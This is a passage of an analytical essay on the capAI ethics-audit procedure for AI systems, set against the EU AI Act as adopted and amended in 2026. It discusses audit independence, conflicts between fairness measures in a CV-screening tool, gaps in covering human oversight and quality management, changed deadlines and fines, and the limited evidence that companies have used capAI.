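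capAI could be defended as more than a checklist. Most items call for a written description or a test result, and the paper presents the audit as a dialogue in which the auditor ensures that the company answers the right questions adequately. But a dialogue needs someone to ask follow-up questions, so this defence again relies on the auditor, whose role capAI leaves undefined.

The paperwork an audit requires may also be useful in itself. Mökander and Floridi cite the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, who argues that public documentation works largely because producing it forces an organisation to think about how to build a system it can present well. At AstraZeneca, one employee said that working with the ethics team had "pushed me to think about my project in different ways". Another could not see what the audit had to do with AI, complaining that the auditors discussed only basic assumptions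 and whether documents were complete. Kroll's argument applies less to capAI's checklist, which stays confidential, than to a document that outsiders will read.

### Convenient values

capAI's authors raise this objection themselves. A company may practise "ethics shopping", choosing principles that justify what it already does, or make the unsupported claims known as bluewashing. They also describe "ethics lobbying", in which an industry uses self-governance to delay or avoid necessary legislation. They observe that large technology companies take a keen interest in ethics audits and that, in other sectors, industries have used their inside knowledge to obtain weaker standards.

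capAI responds to the objection about ethics shopping by arguing that a company must state its principles publicly, which exposes it to scrutiny. Item 2 does require the company to communicate its values externally, so a reader could at least notice that the CV company had left out fairness. The response on bluewashing is more guarded. It claims that an audit can reduce the risk if an independent auditor conducts it and the company publishes the results, but the procedure does not ensure either condition.

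Companies can have mixed motives for an audit without being dishonest. Mökander and Floridi note that publishing ethical principles both guided AstraZeneca's staff and strengthened its brand. When critics attacked Microsoft over facial recognition, the company invited a third party to carry out an ethics audit and called for government regulation, a response that Wen and Holweg classify as a strategy of "validation". An audit that starts as public relations might still uncover a real fault, but customers would have trouble knowing whether it had unless they could read the findings.

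Floridi compares a procedure to water pipes, because good pipes improve the flow of water but not its quality. The comparison is fair, and it shows a limit of capAI. A company with undemanding values could follow every item faithfully and still produce a system that meets only those values.

### Conflicts between values

Some disagreements would remain even if the company were honest and the auditor diligent. The CV tool shortlisted men and women at the same overall rate but missed twice as many suitable women as suitable men. Someone has to judge which of these facts matters more, and measurement alone can't settle the question. In their 2021 commentary, Mökander and Floridi list 16 constraints on ethics-based auditing, ranging from opaque AI systems to uncertainty about who audits whom. They expect research to ease the technical constraints, but write that choosing among incompatible definitions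 of fairness "remains a fundamentally political question".

capAI repeats the point, so critics and authors agree on it. The authors argue that an audit can still bring a company to a decision that is imperfect but publicly defensible. This would be a real gain over a choice that a data scientist makes alone by picking a default setting. But the public has to see a decision before anyone can defend it to them, and capAI's scorecard has no space for the choice of fairness measure or the reasons for it.

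capAI's second reply is that critics should compare an AI system with the people it replaces, not with an ideal. If the company's recruiters had found only 50 of the 100 suitable women, a tool that found 60 would be an improvement, and rejecting it for bias could leave women worse off. The argument is sound but limited, because it does more to justify using the tool than to help anyone choose between two versions of it.

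capAI is inconsistent about where values enter a system. Its introduction speaks of the values embedded in AI systems, while its review of the 106 cases calls algorithms "value-free" and blames bias on programmers and data. If the second view were right, better data would remove most of the difficulty. The CV tool suggests otherwise, because even with perfect data the company would still have to decide what to count as fair.

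### Access for outsiders

Auditing has two traditions. capAI draws on financial accounting, in which a company gives an examiner access to its financial records. The other tradition, according to Hartmann and colleagues, began with government economists who tested for racial discrimination in housing through field experiments that the people being examined had not commissioned.

Hartmann and colleagues want more audits by researchers, journalists and civil society groups. They point out that the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from very large online platforms, while the AI Act has no equivalent for AI systems. They call for access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems. Their criticism is of the law, and it would apply to any internal procedure. They classify both ethics-based audits and internal conformity assessments as lacking independence.

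Outsiders can already learn something about an AI system without permission. A journalist could send the CV tool pairs of applications that differ only in having a man's or a woman's name, then compare how many replies each group gets. This is black-box testing, in which the auditor sees only the system's inputs and outputs. Hartmann and colleagues consider it insufficient because it reveals little about the model or its training data. The journalist might show that the tool favours men without finding out why, and might miss gender bias that results from penalising career breaks, since both CVs in each pair would show the same work history.

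Floridi and colleagues defend restricted access by arguing that a company needs a trusted environment in which to learn from its mistakes, and that authorised auditors can examine sensitive material without exposing trade secrets. But they also call for many different organisations to promote audit frameworks and for official bodies to authorise independent agencies to carry out audits, so they do not claim that internal checks are enough. The two sides therefore disagree less than their wording suggests. Their audits also complement each other, because the CV company can find a gap between men and women before it sells the tool, while outsiders usually arrive after the tool has begun rejecting people. They still disagree about who should see the evidence if the company finds the gap and sells the tool anyway.

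## Does capAI fit the AI Act as adopted, and who has used it?

The capAI procedure does not meet all the requirements for internal control in either the 2021 proposal or the Act that the EU adopted in 2024, although *capAI* claims that it "satisfies all requirements". The largest gaps are in human oversight and quality management.

### Coverage of the legal requirements

Annex VI of the Act sets out internal control in three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Finally, it verifies that the system's design and development process and post-market monitoring are consistent with that documentation.

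capAI helps mainly with the second step. The table below matches its 40 items to the Act generously, counting any item that would produce some of the evidence a provider needs.

| Provision | Requirement | Closest capAI items | What no item asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Risk management throughout the system's life | 12, 16, 24–25, 29–30, 32–34 | Foreseeable misuse; a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable |
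| Article 10 | Data governance | 10–13 | The safeguards for using sensitive data to look for bias |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Technical documentation | Most items | Cybersecurity measures; a list of the standards applied |
| Article 12 | Automatic logging | None | Any logging function |
| Article 13 | Instructions for the organisations using the system | None | The instructions, including known limitations |
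| Article 14 | Human oversight | None | Any oversight measure |
| Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 8, 15–16, 18–26, 31 | Protection against attacks, such as tampering with training data |
| Article 17 | Quality management system | 1–5, 21, 34–38 | A compliance strategy; procedures for reporting serious incidents and dealing with authorities |

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. For the CV-screening tool, that might mean letting recruiters see rejected applications and reinstate candidates. But the company could complete all 40 items for a tool that rejected people automatically and hid their CVs from recruiters. capAI's omission of this requirement is odd, because its introduction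 lists reduced human control among the ethical dangers of AI. Later changes to the law do not explain the omission, since the 2021 proposal already contained the requirement.

capAI has smaller gaps on logging and instructions. In an explanatory chapter, capAI tells providers to plan for automatic logs, and its summary datasheet has an entry for electronic instructions. However, someone working only from the checklist would not learn of either duty.

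Quality management matters more because it is the first thing Annex VI tells a provider to verify. capAI contains a chart of the requirements for internal control, with five rows:

- the conformity assessment
- technical documentation
- the summary datasheet
- post-launch monitoring and logging
- the optional scorecard

A quality management system is not among them. Both assessment routes require one, but it appears only in the chart for assessments by a notified body, as a sixth row. Van Schaik, the Leiden student who built software for capAI, also remarked that capAI does not supply one.

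capAI does seem to be written for companies that already have such a system, and its items on values, responsibility, testing and complaints could become part of one. Even so, capAI's warning that it helps with only some of the requirements is more accurate than the claim in its introduction. A provider could use capAI to organise its evidence on data and model performance, but would need other material for the other requirements.

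### Changes between the proposal and the Act

capAI's title page promises regular updates to reflect changes in the proposed regulation. SSRN lists no revision after July 2022, two years before the EU published the final Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, has since made further changes.

The core provisions, Articles 9 to 15, Article 17, Article 43 and Annex VI, kept their numbers in the final AI Act, but many others moved. capAI refers readers to Article 51 for registration, but that article now concerns powerful general-purpose AI models. Annex I, which capAI describes as a list of AI techniques, is now a list of product safety laws. The Act also now calls the organisation using a system a "deployer" rather than a "user".

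| Subject | 2021 proposal | Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| EU declaration of conformity | Article 48 | Article 47 |
| Registration | Article 51 | Article 49 |
| Post-market monitoring | Article 61 | Article 72 |
| Serious incidents | Article 62 | Article 73 |
| Errors and gaps in data | Data must be free of errors and complete | The same, "to the best extent possible" |
| How long providers keep logs | An appropriate period | An appropriate period of at least six months |
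| Maximum fine for a prohibited practice | €30 million or 6% of turnover | €35 million or 7% |
| Maximum fine for breaching the data requirements | €30 million or 6% | €15 million or 3% |
| Maximum fine for most other breaches | €20 million or 4% | €15 million or 3% |
| Maximum fine for misleading the authorities | €10 million or 2% | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Provider's entry in the public database | 12 items | 13 items |

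The new wording on data addresses one of Mökander and colleagues' 2021 complaints, that error-free data may be unattainable. It still sets no error rate, so the CV company must decide what "best extent possible" means for its own training data.

The fines changed most for small companies. The maximum for large companies is a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized ones it is now whichever is lower. Suppose the CV company has 100 employees and an annual turnover of €20 million. Under the proposal, it risked a fine of up to €30 million for poor training data, while the maximum under the Act is 3% of its turnover, or €600,000. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category.

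The extra database item is a short description of the system's data, inputs and operating logic. capAI's datasheet lacks it, so a provider that copied the datasheet would submit an incomplete entry. The provider could write most of the description from its answers to items 10 and 14, which cover the data and the source of the model.

Among stand-alone systems, only biometric ones may need a notified body. This rule did not change in substance, so capAI's flowchart is still wrong. The European Parliament and Council confirmed the rule in the omnibus by limiting the official codes for notified bodies' work on stand-alone systems to biometrics. They also clarified that a manufacturer does not need a third-party assessment merely because its product contains a high-risk AI safety component, if the product's own safety law does not require one.

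capAI has no item for deciding whether a system qualifies for the exemption in Article 6(3) of the final Act. Under that article, a system in one of the listed areas may be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that judgement and register the system. A system that profiles people cannot be exempt, and a tool for ranking job applicants almost certainly profiles them.

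capAI assumes that a company collects data, trains a model and tests it. In 2026, the CV company might instead build its tool on another firm's general-purpose model, such as a large language model. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the Parliament and Council added a chapter on general-purpose models after the 2021 proposal. The chapter, which has applied since August 2025, requires suppliers to give documentation to companies that build on their models. The CV company would need this documentation because it could not inspect the training data itself.

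capAI's item 14 asks only for the source of the model. Under Article 25, as the European Parliament and Council amended it, the company and its supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the company needs to comply. If one firm develops both the model and the recruitment tool, the Commission's AI Office supervises the tool instead of a national authority.

The final Act gives some rights to people who never use the system. An employer must tell job applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. A rejected applicant whom the decision significantly affects may ask the employer for a clear explanation of the system's role. These duties fall on the employer, but it will depend on the CV system's provider for much of the explanation. capAI's complaints process covers only users of the system, so a provider following it might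 have no explanation ready.

The adopted Act eases the timing problem with item 31, which requires results from production, because Article 60 lets providers test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before launch. The CV company would need the authorities to approve its testing plan and applicants to give informed consent, and it would have to be able to reverse or disregard the tool's decisions. Such a pilot could supply at least some of the evidence for item 31.

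### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, the requirements that capAI was meant to help with do not yet apply. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the regulation containing it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original starting date, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a reproduction of the official text.

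The European Parliament and Council set two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed areas, including recruitment and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices

They cited late standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons. A company that completes capAI for a recruitment tool before the first of these dates is preparing for a legal duty that does not yet apply.

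Some systems will stay outside the rules for longer. If the CV company launches its tool in November 2027, the high-risk requirements will apply only once the company significantly changes the tool's design. Until then, it may keep selling the same version to new customers. The omnibus leaves open whether retraining the model on new CVs would count as a significant change, which matters for a tool whose performance declines without retraining. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

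This arrangement weakens the commercial case for an early assessment. A provider can avoid the requirements for a time by launching before the deadline and leaving the design unchanged. It would still have to obey data protection and discrimination law, and customers might still ask for evidence.

### Standards and official guidance

capAI was partly a stopgap until harmonised standards arrived, and the wait has been long. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed it, and then missed an extended deadline of August 2025. The European Parliament reports that one standard, on quality management systems for AI providers, came out in October 2026, while the rest were still in development.

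That first standard covers capAI's second-largest gap, after human oversight. A company could use the standard to build its quality management system and capAI's items to collect evidence about each AI system. Before relying on the standard for a presumption of conformity, a provider should check that the Official Journal has published a reference to it.

CEN-CENELEC's technical report *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024) reviews methods and tools for assessing AI products, processes, management systems and organisations. It is closer to capAI's subject than the quality management standard is, but it is not a harmonised standard.

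More help is due from the Commission before the duties begin. Under the omnibus, the European Parliament and Council require it to produce:

- guidance on post-market monitoring, with a voluntary template for the monitoring plan, by 2 September 2027
- guidelines on combining the Act with product safety law, by 1 August 2027
- a simplified form for the technical documentation of small and mid-sized companies, which notified bodies must accept
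- guidelines on which parts of a quality management system small and medium-sized companies may simplify

The monitoring template would overlap with capAI's items 32 to 38, and the simplified form would overlap with much of the rest. A small provider would then have little reason to prefer an academic form based on the 2021 proposal. In the meantime, the European Commission's *AI Act* web page directs companies with questions to an official service desk.

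Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has already published guides to conformity assessment, quality management and human oversight. These guides do not bind courts or other countries' authorities, but unlike capAI, they are based on the final Act and come from a body with a role in enforcing it.

The Future of Privacy Forum's unofficial *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) is organised by legal requirement. For example, its questions on Article 15 cover accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This makes a provider less likely to miss a whole requirement, though the guide predates the new deadlines. capAI is organised by stage of development, which is more useful to engineers, who need to know what to record while they are building the model. A company could reasonably follow capAI and use the guide to check for gaps.

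### Evidence of use

capAI has attracted many readers. By late July 2026, SSRN's page for *capAI* showed 24,195 downloads and 60,476 views of the abstract. These are large numbers for an academic working paper, but they cannot show how many companies have completed the checklist. Students, lawyers and competitors download papers too, and one interested company may account for several downloads.

The OECD includes capAI in its online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI and invites anyone who has used a tool to submit a use case. In January 2026, capAI's entry had none. This is weak evidence that capAI has gone unused, because companies may have used it without reporting it, especially since the checklist is confidential. The listing is also weak evidence of quality, because the OECD states that it does not vet or endorse the tools.

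The law firm CMS described capAI's three documents in *Complying with future AI regulations in Europe*. The 2026 article *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, in *Technology and Regulation*, names the work of Floridi and colleagues as a notable exception in a literature that mostly treats the details of individual procedures as secondary. This fairly reflects capAI's place in the academic debate, but it doesn't show whether companies have used capAI.

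The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that runs a website on the Act, makes the most direct statement about companies. On its undated page *Assessment*, online in April 2025, it says the tool "is being validated with firms at the moment", but gives no names, number of firms or results. If the validation took place, its findings could show how long the 40 items take, which ones companies cannot answer, and whether any company changed an AI system because of them.

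### CompAI

The best-documented trial connected with capAI tested CompAI, van Schaik's open-source program for producing capAI's internal review, datasheet and scorecard. He thought companies needed guidance to use capAI well and that nobody had yet made the procedure user-friendly.

CompAI also has five maturity levels for rating how far a system and its organisation have progressed, so a company can record a partial answer instead of only marking an item as done. For item 37, for example, a company with an informal complaints address could rate itself below one that regularly reviews its complaints process. The levels make the checklist more useful for planning work, and managers can see where the documentation is weakest, which they can't do with capAI's plain form.

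Van Schaik based CompAI on the 2021 proposal because the law was still changing and the proposal was the most stable text available. CompAI therefore has the same gaps as capAI, including the missing items on human oversight, and its datasheet is also out of date.

He asked two respondents, from the organisations DEUS and BUKO, to review the program. They gave it usability scores of 75 and 87.5, and he concluded that professionals considered it highly useful. They also suggested making the checklist quicker to complete and usable without detailed knowledge of the AI Act, which capAI was supposed to turn into practical steps.

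Two favourable opinions are encouraging for a student project but too few to establish demand. The review recorded respondents' opinions of the software but did not test whether using it made an AI system fairer or more likely to comply with the law. One respondent saw no need for such a tool until the Act applied, which for a company selling recruitment software is now December 2027.
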